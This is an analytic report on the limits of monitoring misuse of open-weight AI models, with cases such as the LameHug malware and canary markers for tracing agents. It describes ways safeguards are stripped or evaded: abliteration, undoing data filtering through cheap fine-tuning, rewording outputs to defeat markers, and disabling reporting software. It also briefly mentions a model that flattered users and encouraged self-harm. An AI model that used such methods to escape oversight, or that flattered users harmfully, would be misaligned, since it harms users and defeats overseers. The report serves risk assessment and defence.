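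A monitor could also compare more detailed summaries or embeddings, but this would reduce privacy further unless secure hardware or cryptography kept them hidden during the comparison. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such techniques can provide stronger guarantees than a written policy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

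A system that connected all of one provider's customers might still miss some of its models' users. When a business uses EFS through Amazon or Google, that cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays inside its environment, so two separate systems would monitor an operator with accounts on both clouds.

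## What a developer loses when the weights are public

A provider under zero data retention (ZDR) still runs the model and knows who pays for it. The developer of an open-weight model loses both advantages for each copy that someone downloads. But monitoring serves several purposes, and other people could serve some of them.

### The lost functions

| Function | What the developer loses on self-hosted copies | Who could take over |
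|---|---|---|
| Noticing an operation | Everything | Victims and security firms, once the operation reaches them |
| Connecting its parts | Everything | Investigators, for parts that leave traces outside the operator's machine |
| Identifying the operator | All account and payment evidence | Police, intelligence agencies and security firms |
| Warning victims | Everything, unless an outsider tells the developer | The same investigators, usually later |
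| Cutting off access | Everything for existing copies; the developer can still stop new downloads from its own page | Hosts and companies that rent out hardware, for their own customers |
| Correcting safeguards | Part: the developer can fix the next version | Hosts and app developers, for their own services |
| Measuring how common a misuse is | Everything | Nobody for self-hosted copies; hosts can count their own traffic |

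Outsiders can sometimes notice an operation from its effects. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But outsiders can't notice an operation until its effects reach them. If the group in Yemen that used Claude for guidance software had instead run a model with public weights on its own machines, outsiders would have had no victim's network to inspect, and no effects to notice until somebody fired the weapon.

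The same limit applies to connecting the parts of a task. An investigator can piece together a break-in from the victim's records, but the attacker's planning, failed attempts and unused tools stay on their own machine. A company that rents out the hardware knows who its customer is and can normally see how hard the processors are working, but not what the customer asks the model.

Victims are also warned later. During the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could see the targets in its own records and notified organisations while it was still mapping the operation. An investigator without those records usually starts from one victim and has to work out who the others are.

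The developer also can't undo a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do this with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that a developer can still slow the spread by stopping downloads, or offer a safer replacement. Neither measure stops operators from using copies they already have.

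Developers lose less of their ability to correct safeguards, because many also run their open-weight models as a service and can study misuse there to improve the next release. But the improvement reaches only people who install that release, and anyone exploiting a weakness in the old one has a good reason to keep using it.

Download counts are a poor substitute for measuring use. One download might serve thousands of people or sit unused on a disk, and people can share copies of the file without adding to the count.

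Several parties could share the work. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop, gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent. The developer can screen the training data, a hosting service can remove models built to make such images, app developers can add detection and reporting tools, and social media platforms can limit the spread. This division suits images because people who misuse them often share them on a platform. It helps much less against someone who runs the model at home, writes their own app and publishes nothing.

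### Why built-in reporting software does not restore the view

A developer could release its model with a program that reports suspicious use, but users could disable that program. The weights are a file of numbers and can't send reports themselves. A separate program loads them and passes text in and out, and whoever controls the machine chooses that program. They can delete the reporting code, block its network connection or feed it invented conversations. Casper and colleagues call external safeguards of this kind "trivial" for users to disable.

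The UK AI Security Institute notes that safeguards released alongside a model can still prevent accidental harm, stop unsophisticated users and help businesses build safer products. But they could be worse than useless for measuring misuse, because the people it matters most to observe are the first to disappear from the data.

Suppose 100,000 people host a model themselves and 100 of them misuse it. If 95% of the honest users leave usage reporting on but only 10% of the misusers do, the developer receives data from about 94,900 honest users and 10 misusers. Even with a perfect detector, the developer would estimate the rate of misuse at about 1 in 9,500, when the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The developer couldn't correct the estimate without knowing how many of the people who turned reporting off misused the model, and many would have turned it off just to protect their privacy.

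Training the reporting into the weights would make it harder to remove. For example, a model could learn to hide notes about earlier steps in its outputs, so that a later session would recognise a task that had been split up. An operator could defeat this by having another model reword the outputs, or by training the model to stop leaving notes. Even if the notes survived and helped the model refuse, the developer would learn nothing from them.

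### How much the loss matters

The reason to take the loss seriously is how capable open-weight models have become. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that attackers can now run long hacking tasks "from the shadows" with a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Saxe expects an underground market in access to such models, like the existing markets for malware and stolen passwords. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep AI's hacking abilities away from malicious users.

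Some of the warnings come from companies that sell closed models. After Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* is sceptical of such claims and says a few leading labs tell a story in which open models are dangerous and their own are safe. Brockman could still be right, even though OpenAI has a commercial interest in the claim.

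Tests in July 2026 gave both sides some support. British and American government institutes ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to TechInformed, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 also scored higher than GLM-5.2 when the US standards agency NIST ran it on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, with a score of 32%. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. With their safeguards off, the most capable closed models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

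This was a reasonable argument against alarm in July, but it soon weakened. Moonshot's next model, released in October, solved most of the tasks in a different test that required exactly this outcome.

Defenders of open weights also have replies that do not depend on the models being weak:

- **Closed providers miss a lot.** Even the stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues built missed about a third of attack campaigns when they hid them among 100 times as much harmless traffic. The developer of an open-weight model therefore gives up a partial view, not a complete one. But a partial view is worth more against a long operation, because the provider gets many chances. If a provider had an independent 10% chance of catching an operation each week, it would catch 88% of those that lasted 20 weeks.
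- **Each provider sees only its own traffic.** In the life-sciences case, another company received the requests that Claude had refused. This shows that a ban often only moves an operator elsewhere. If the operator moves to another provider, that company may notice, but if the operator moves to a self-hosted model, no provider gets a second chance.
- **Local use protects privacy.** A law firm that hosts its own model doesn't have to trust anyone's retention policy or worry that a court will order a provider to keep its conversations. No developer can offer this protection to honest users and withhold it from everyone else.
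- **Independent researchers gain access.** For example, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports tests that the security company ran on its own copy of the model. Defenders can benefit as well. Z.ai says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, as Axios reported.

The privacy reply seems the most persuasive, because the benefit is certain and widely shared. The research reply is also sound, but it doesn't replace the lost view of usage. Publishing the weights makes it much easier to study what a model can do, but much harder to study what people do with it. Irregular could learn what Kimi K3 is able to do, while the outside teams in Anthropic's 2026 pilot learned something about how people use Claude.

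### What evidence would measure the added risk

Counting the attacks that used a self-hosted model would overstate the risk that its release added, since some of the attackers would have managed without it. Three groups need different treatment:

- A share *a* would otherwise have used a monitored service, and the provider would have stopped a fraction *d* of them in time.
- A share *c* would have had no capable model and would have given up.
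- The rest would have succeeded with another model that nobody monitors.

If *n* successful operations used the model, the release added roughly *n*(*ad* + *c*) of them. With invented values of *n* = 1,000, *a* = 30%, *d* = 40% and *c* = 20%, the release added 320 operations. Of these, 120 succeeded because no provider was watching and 200 because the model was available at all. The other 680 would have succeeded without the release.

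The formula also explains why people can disagree about one release while agreeing about open weights in general. If a similar open-weight model already exists, most operators belong to the third group and one more release has little effect, though the combined effect of all such releases could be large.

Researchers could estimate some of these quantities. Investigators could record which model an attacker used and where it ran, which would help estimate *n*. Providers could plant test campaigns in their own traffic and publish how many they stopped, which would give *d*. The shares are harder to estimate because they depend on what people would have done in other circumstances. Prosecutions and seized computers might offer clues, but only about operators the police caught.

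Until someone collects this evidence, people will be tempted to judge how much misuse occurs from the number of public reports. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. The paper is right that this evidence is weak, though it isn't worthless. If each attack had a 2% chance of producing a public report that named the open-weight model, 20 attacks would have about a 67% chance of producing no reports, and 100 attacks about a 13% chance. An absence of reports would therefore be some evidence against there having been 100 attacks, but it would hardly help distinguish 20 attacks from none. It also wouldn't support the claim that hidden misuse must be common.

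Counting published cases of misuse would make closed models look more heavily misused than open ones, even if the reverse were true. Anthropic can describe thousands of fake dating profiles because it had the logs, but a developer has no such logs when other people run its open model on their own hardware.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Because developers can do so little after release, much of the effort goes into the model itself. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor and encourages safeguards before release instead. Technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute judged that among the most important methods are filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, and having testers audit the model with full access to its weights.

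Moonshot tried the first method on Kimi K3.1 Pro. As Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed that the model was getting better at hacking in the later stages of training, although nobody had tried to teach it to. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

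To measure the effect, Moonshot gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, along with the source code and a short hint. The model had three attempts to run code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
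| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. A model that solves four out of five such tasks is still very useful to an attacker.

According to Maier, Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep an open release from pushing the limits of hacking ability, and K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company also argues that open access helps defenders check old code that rarely gets a security review. The removal succeeded by these standards, since a rival open model already scored higher. But the removal did little to replace the monitoring that a closed provider could do.

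Filtering may work especially poorly for hacking, because a model that understands code well enough to fix a flaw has already learned much of what it needs to exploit one. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and they leave open whether it can separate abilities as closely connected as attacking and defending computers.

### How long the removal lasts

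Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it further on data of their choice, to teach it what the developer left out. Filtering the training data resists this better than methods applied after the main training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences against malicious fine-tuning, and in all 72 runs, continued training left the model more harmful than it was at release.

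Safeguards that are harder to remove can still be cheap to undo. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models that predict protein properties, some with all viral proteins removed from the data. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well on others. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing data until they matched the unfiltered ones. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. They estimate that undoing the filtering in an earlier language model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost less than $100.

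These prices don't include the work of finding suitable data. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, but a weapons programme's notes are not, so an attacker might find some gaps much harder to fill than others. The tests also measured skill at prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost of restoring a model rose with its size, and suggested that cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If the cost rose in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times as large would cost about $8,000. That would deter a curious amateur but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. This extrapolation is very rough, since nobody has tested it at that scale.

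A newer method makes the model actively worse at the unwanted subject while it is still learning everything else. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They first filtered out the most medical documents. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

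θ ← θ − η∇*L*(ordinary text)

θ ← θ + *c*η∇*L*(medical text)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *L* for its prediction error, η for the step size and *c* for the strength of the suppression. The first step reduces the error and the second increases it.

Glarou and Jaggi then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring the model's prediction error on such text down to that of an unfiltered model. At 113 million parameters, the attacker needed about 3 times as much text for the suppressed model as for one that had only been through filtering. At about 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed 20 times as much. For a model of that size with unlearning applied after training, the attacker needed only about 1.5 times as much. General performance barely changed, although the suppressed model lost somewhat more of its knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

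The trend is encouraging, but the absolute numbers are small. Twenty times as much data came to 2.09 million tokens, about the length of 15 or 20 books and roughly 0.01% of the model's original training data. Full recovery would take more than that, because prediction error recovered faster than performance on medical questions. But nobody has shown that the advantage holds for a model with trillions of parameters, or for a subject like hacking that the developer can't cleanly separate from other subjects.

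### Testing modified versions and releasing in stages

Since users will modify the model, the UK AI Security Institute recommends that testers fine-tune it for harmful tasks before release and measure how capable it becomes. The developer can use this estimate of the worst case to decide whether to publish the weights. But it can't use the estimate to predict how many people will modify the model this way, or what they will do with the result. Testers may also miss a cheaper method that someone else finds a year later.

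In a staged release, the developer first offers the model only through its own service and publishes the weights later. Until then, it can observe usage as a closed provider does. It can look for uses it did not expect, estimate how common they are, correct the model, and still change its mind about publishing. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. Moonshot served Kimi K3 for eleven days in July before publishing the weights, and the British and American institutes released their assessment during that time.

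Two weeks is a short time to observe usage, though. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the hosted model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. If a certain kind of operation begins once a month on average, the chance that one will begin within those twelve days is only about one in three, and the developer would still have to detect it. A longer period would help, but an operator who knows the weights are coming can wait for them.

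## Companies that run open-weight models for others

Many people who use open-weight models never download the weights. They send requests to a host, a company that runs the model for them. They often do this through a router, which gives a customer one account for many models and passes each request to a host that runs the chosen one. Hosts and routers can therefore see some of the use that the developer cannot.

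Convenience is a big reason developers use these companies. Developers surveyed by the research company SlashData often struggle to deploy and scale models, keep them up to date and pay for the infrastructure. A hosted service takes over that work.

### How much use passes through routers

Two routers have published useful figures. One is OpenRouter, which offered over 300 models from more than 60 providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic. By late 2025, open-weight models were processing about a third of the tokens.

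The open-weight share on the router run by the web company Vercel has risen quickly. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) puts it at 11% in April 2026, 29% in June and 36% in July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives a record 62% on 22 August and about half over the latest two months. Vercel's monthly figures count only models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, so the full open-weight share was probably higher.

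These percentages describe the routers' customers, who may be unusually willing to switch models. The investor Tunguz, who analyses OpenRouter's data, writes that open models are still only a fraction of all AI use. Aubakirova and colleagues say their data exclude, among other things, business usage, locally hosted models and companies' internal systems.

We also can't calculate from these figures what share of open-weight use goes through hosts, because nobody has counted the rest. If hosts processed 40 trillion open-weight tokens in a month, they could observe 80% of open-weight use if self-hosted models processed 10 trillion, but only 20% if self-hosted models processed 160 trillion.

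More than half of open-weight usage on OpenRouter was roleplay and storytelling, so a host looking for a fraud like the dating-app network would have to search through a lot of similar but legitimate traffic.

### From the app to the hardware

Suppose someone types a message into an app whose maker uses a router. The router sends the message to a host, and the host runs the model on hardware it rents from a cloud company. Each company has a different view:

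| Company | Content | Customer it can identify | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| App maker | The whole conversation | The person typing, if the app requires an account or payment | Whatever the app records |
| Router | Passes through its systems | The app maker, from its account and billing details | Time, model, host and number of tokens |
| Host | The prompt and the answer | The router, or the app maker if there is no router | Number of tokens and the load on its machines |
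| Hardware company | Normally none | The host | Rental period, processor load and network traffic |

When requests pass through a router, the text and the customer's identity can end up with different companies. The host has the text that a stateful monitor needs, but it may receive requests from thousands of unrelated people under the router's name. The router can tell its customers apart but may not keep the text.

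OpenRouter, for example, logs technical data about each request, and its billing records include the customer's country or region. It also sorts about 0.25% of prompts and answers by topic, taking them only from customers who agree to this in return for a discount. The classifier processes at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, and OpenRouter uses the results only as totals, which it does not link to customers.

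This is a sensible way to study usage, but it would be almost useless for finding an attack split into parts. If an operator who had opted in sent 40 requests, the sample would have about a 10% chance of including any of them. A campaign of 10,000 requests would contribute about 25 to the sample, with nothing to show that they belonged together.

Unlike any single provider, a router can follow a customer from one model to another. If both models in the life-sciences case had been behind one router, it could have connected Claude's refusals to the later requests to the other model, provided it read the content. The change of model alone would have been weak evidence, because such changes are common. Vercel found that three in four teams with substantial traffic in both June and July had moved at least a tenth of their usage between models.

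### Rules and monitoring

Hosts and routers generally forbid illegal uses such as malware and fraud in their terms of service. These terms give a host grounds for closing an account, but the host still has to notice the misuse. When a router is the host's direct customer, closing its account would cut off all the router's users, so the host would normally need the router's help to act against one person.

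There is little public evidence of how closely hosts monitor the use of open-weight models. Amazon's rule on storing flagged traffic for OpenAI's models, for instance, exempts the open-weight ones. Google sells access to open-weight models through its cloud and also publishes regular reports on AI misuse. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) lists as its sources Google's own Gemini model, investigations by its security company Mandiant, and the group's research, not customers' use of open-weight models on Google's cloud. A company can therefore actively report misuse of its own model while telling the public little about the other models it hosts.

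### Malware that asked a hosted model for commands

The LameHug case shows what a host might have contributed. In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned of emails to government bodies that appeared to come from a ministry official and had malware in the attachment. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), the malware used an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, to turn fixed descriptions into commands, then ran them on the victim's computer to collect technical details and copy documents.

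CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to the hacking group APT28. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) describes the group as controlled by Russian special services. Google calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL and also lists it as observed in real operations.

The malware reached the model through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and using AI models. In *Analyzing LAMEHUG*, Simonovich (2025) found addresses in the code that indicate Hugging Face's router passed the text requests to a host called Hyperbolic. Some versions were disguised as image generators and requested a picture from a model at another host, Nebius, while stealing files in the background. Nebius would have received only the image request, which contained nothing about the theft.

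Simonovich estimates that the attackers used about 270 access tokens, which are credentials for the service. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, Google said the tokens were stolen. If so, the account records would have led first to the victims of the theft.

A single request would have looked much like a system administrator's. The user asked for commands that list a computer's hardware and copy its documents, without mentioning that the computer belonged to somebody else. Each credential could also have been used very little. If 100 infected computers had each sent two requests, spread evenly over 270 credentials, most credentials would have been used once or not at all.

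But the prompts were fixed, which makes this a much easier case than most divided tasks. A search for identical text across accounts could have found the repeated requests without judging their meaning. According to Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, the malware sent the prompts in an encoded form that the model could still read. The encoding might have confused a classifier, but it would not have hidden the repetition, because identical prompts have identical encodings.

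The logs might have been most useful after CERT-UA found the malware. Because the malware ran on victims' computers, its requests would normally have come from the victims' network addresses. If Hugging Face had kept the text of the prompts, or a fingerprint of it, it could have searched for the known prompts and listed the organisations to warn. Neither SSSCIP nor Simonovich describes such a search. Hyperbolic could have run the same search, but it may have seen only Hugging Face's address.

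Wiz argues that the attackers gained little by calling a model, since they could have generated the commands in advance, tested them and put them in the malware. Calling the model also probably left a record at the AI service, which could have cut them off in a longer campaign. Wiz contrasts this with PromptLock, an academic project that security researchers first mistook for criminal ransomware. PromptLock used a local model, so no outside service could have recorded or blocked its requests.

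Malware that calls a hosted model also has to carry a credential, and researchers can find that credential without the host's help. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a search through a year of files on VirusTotal, a service where people submit suspicious software, that found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys for AI services. Many of the keys may have come from ordinary programs whose developers had carelessly left them inside, so the researchers also searched for prompts and checked whether they looked malicious. A host that received a list of these keys could check which accounts they belonged to and what else those accounts had done.

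### Requests that went to a different company

The customer may be wrong about which companies handle its requests, as Kimi's users were when Moonshot passed theirs to Claude. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had done the same with some of its customers' requests.

DeepSeek appears to have deliberately chosen which requests to forward. Anthropic writes that DeepSeek's systems looked for text identifying users of certain coding tools, including OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code, and forwarded the requests of selected users. Moonshot used a network of fraudulent accounts, most of which seemed to be in Singapore and Japan.

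Some of the exposed material was highly sensitive:

- A Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data covered hundreds of cameras in the city of Chengdu.
- A DeepSeek customer working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry exposed working credentials for a government database.
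- Engineers using DeepSeek were building a system for a Chinese city's police that matched people's movements with police records.

These customers had presumably accepted that a Chinese company would handle their data, but they had no reason to expect an American company to read it. People who chose an American or European router could also be affected, since Anthropic says many of the conversations fed to Claude came through routers popular in those regions. Their requests could pass through an app maker, a router, a Chinese laboratory and a reseller network before reaching Anthropic.

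The requests also happened to show Anthropic how people misused other companies' models. Anthropic could recognise the surveillance work from the content, but the account details belonged to the relay. No one could rely on this information for safety, because it was available only while Moonshot and DeepSeek were forwarding traffic, and Anthropic bans the accounts they used.

Some intermediaries may exist to collect conversations. Anthropic says that MiniMax sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service offered no Chinese models, including MiniMax's own, which led Anthropic to conclude that its purpose was to gather training data. That inference is reasonable, but a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can already get them easily.

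### Checking who rents the hardware

The last company in the chain is the one that owns the chips. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including those who buy through foreign resellers. The companies would also have to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

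The identity checks rest on an executive order from January 2021, and the reporting duty rests on one from October 2023. In January 2025, before the department had made the rule final, President Trump revoked the 2023 order but left the 2021 order in place. Cloud companies would have no duty to follow the proposed rule unless the department issued a final version.

Even then it would do little about misuse of existing models, because the reporting duty concerned training, and most people who misuse an open-weight model only need to run it. The 2021 order also covers services on which customers can run software they choose. A host that only answers requests to models it has installed would probably fall outside that definition.

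A company that rents out machines may also know who its customers are without knowing what they do with the machines. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's report rented ten machines from Amazon's cloud and used them to download 1.8 million Android apps, take them apart and search the code for passwords and keys. Amazon would have had the name on the account, which may not have been the criminal's, and could have measured the load. But security researchers also take apart apps in bulk to look for exposed passwords, so Amazon could not have identified a crime from the load alone. Anthropic could see the purpose because the affiliate was using Claude.

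A cloud company can recognise the training of a very large model from the load on its chips, because that keeps thousands of connected chips busy for weeks. But if someone runs a downloaded model on eight chips to plan break-ins, the load may look the same as that of a small company's customer-service bot. And if a host rents the eight chips, they may be processing requests from many people at once, so the cloud company can't tell from the load what any one of them is doing.

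An identity check could still help after an investigator has traced an attack to a rented machine, because the cloud company could say who paid for the machine. The check would help less if the customer used a false identity or a stolen card, as the operators of many fraudulent Claude accounts did.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

A victim, by contrast, can often see what an AI agent did but not which company's model it used or who was paying. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its evaluations. Nobody could say who was responsible until the two investigations came together.

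They propose planting a marker, which they call a canary, in something the agent will read. The procedure has four steps:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, secretly picks a set of markers.
2. It puts them where the agent will come across them, perhaps in a reply to the agent's message or on a web page it is about to visit, and notes the time.
3. It sends the markers and a narrow time window to the company that hosts the model.
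4. The company searches its logs for requests that contain enough of the markers and identifies the matching session and account.

If the operator is not trying to hide, the marker can be a made-up reference number, which Chocron and colleagues found worked almost perfectly. An operator who is trying to hide can remove the number by having software reword everything before the agent's model sees it. Against such operators, the researchers instead use features of the content that the agent needs for its work, such as the topic and tone of a phone call or the subject and layout of a web page. Changing those features makes the agent worse at its task. The researchers report that these markers survived attempts to disguise them.

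The time window matters because such features also occur by chance. Suppose the authorised body chooses one of eight options for each of four features, and all 4,096 combinations are equally common. If the host handles 100,000 requests during the window, about 24 will match by chance. If it handles 1,000, the expected number is about 0.24. Real features are not equally common, so an investigator would want to repeat the test before accusing anyone.

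The method depends on the host keeping the text of requests, with times and account details, at least until the search. Zero data retention would normally rule this out. Chocron and colleagues include open-weight models served through companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, but a search there might need the host's records to find the marked text and the router's records to match it to a customer, so both companies would have to have kept them.

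A victim usually doesn't know which company to ask, either, so the authorised body might have to send the same request to many. The relayed traffic makes this even harder, because a marker read by an agent supposedly using Kimi could turn up in Anthropic's logs, under a reseller's fraudulent account. Anthropic would find the session but would need Moonshot's help to identify the agent's owner.

This method would have missed LameHug for a different reason. LameHug's prompts were fixed, so nothing an investigator planted on a victim's computer would have reached the model. But the prompts themselves could have served as the marker instead.

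Every search also covers the requests of people unconnected to the attack. Searching for a reference number reveals little about them, but searching for a combination of topic and tone requires software to interpret everyone's requests in the window. Chocron and colleagues would have the host authenticate each search request, limit how many it accepts and keep a record for audit. Those rules are important because the bodies authorised to request searches include private companies as well as the police. Somebody could use the same method to find out who runs a journalist's research agent, and the host would have to recognise that the search request was improper.

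The researchers exclude agents whose operators host the model themselves. A marker can still reach such an agent, but the only record would be on the operator's machine.

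## Evidence of self-hosted use

When people host a model themselves, no company keeps a record of their requests that investigators could search. Outsiders can only look for traces left before or after the model is used. They can count downloads, scan the internet for open servers, set up decoys, analyse malicious programs and collect reports from victims.

### Downloads and derivatives

Hugging Face publishes download counts for most of its models, and researchers can collect them daily. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 leading open-weight language models, which together had passed 2 billion downloads by March 2026. Any request for a model's files counts as a download, even if it comes from an automated program, so a developer whose test system fetches a model every hour adds about 720 downloads a month.

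Automated downloads inflate the totals most for small models, which developers often use in tests. In February 2026, six small Qwen models from Alibaba had about as many downloads as all the tracked models of six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tries to remove automated traffic by counting a download only if the model is less than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. But this filter also excludes downloads by people who deliberately keep using an old model with a known weakness.

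Lambert and Brand found that downloads correlate strongly with other measures of use, so download counts are a reasonable way to compare the popularity of models. They can't be used to find an operation, because they don't show who downloaded a model or why.

Derivatives, models made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting an existing one, are a little more informative. Uploaders usually name the parent model and often describe what the new one is for. But someone who fine-tunes a model to commit fraud has no reason to upload the result.

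### Models with their safeguards removed

In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" brings up about 7,000 models. Abliteration means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. Casper's figure is only a count of search results, but several studies have made more careful counts.

The newest evidence comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which found 12,360 repositories, or project pages, associated with removing safeguards, dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. Only 3,471 held original modified models, while 8,164 held compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, and the rest held merged models and harmful training data. A language model sorted the repositories, and nobody measured how often it was wrong.

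Older counts used different definitions:

- Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 uncensored models by tracing their links to known uncensored models and training data. Their count includes models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which alone had more than 19 million downloads.
- Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories by searching names, tags and descriptions for words including "uncensored" and "roleplay". In a test of 20 of these models, they complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

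These two figures use different definitions, so comparing them by date would wrongly suggest that the number of such models fell in 2025. A trend within one study is more reliable. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original modified models per month before the release of Heretic, a tool that removes safeguards with a single command, and about 338 per month afterwards.

Heretic also makes future counts of published models less useful. According to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the tool can modify a model in a few minutes. People who can do this themselves don't need to download someone else's version, so the number of published models could fall while use rises.

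Applications built on these models are closer to evidence of use. 10a Labs found 1,643 on the code-sharing site GitHub and classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as hacking and fraud. The others had functions that could be harmful or legitimate. Even a malicious application may have no users besides its author. The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. WYSU mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, but outsiders have no conversation logs to check the claim against.

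### Servers left open to the internet

Many people host models with Ollama, a free program that by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. A user can open it to the internet by changing one setting, and it has no built-in password check. Scanners find servers opened this way by contacting internet addresses and checking whether the reply looks like Ollama's.

Three studies produced very different totals:

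- SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 servers over 293 days. About 23,000 of them made up a persistent core that produced most of the activity.
- Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses in total, but only 16,059 on the last day.
- Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 servers on one day. After removing those that looked like decoys, Censys had about 10,600 left.

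The cumulative totals are much larger because servers come and go and internet addresses change. In Xu and colleagues' data, the median address was visible for five days. A home computer that got a new address every week could appear as 52 servers in a year. Scans can also miss servers. Xu and colleagues checked only Ollama's standard port, but Censys found more than a quarter of servers on other ports.

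An open server is not necessarily usable by strangers. Censys sent two harmless questions to each of the 10,600 servers it had found, and only about 1,500 answered at least one. In Xu and colleagues' scans, the most common model had only 135 million parameters and would be little help with a serious attack, though some of those servers may also have had larger models.

Evidence of misuse is even more limited. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers, or about one in 870, with standard instructions for the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number may be higher because the scan could read only some servers' instructions. But people also use such instructions for fiction and role-play, so the figure doesn't measure crime.

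Scans find only people who left a server open, often by accident. A criminal who runs a model on a laptop and keeps Ollama's default settings won't appear in these scans. Researchers therefore can't estimate total self-hosted misuse by scaling up what they find on open servers.

Scans can still help defenders warn owners that their servers are open before strangers use those servers. But the owners can be hard to trace. SentinelLABS couldn't tell what kind of network nearly a fifth of the servers were on, and an address registered to a cloud company identifies only that company.

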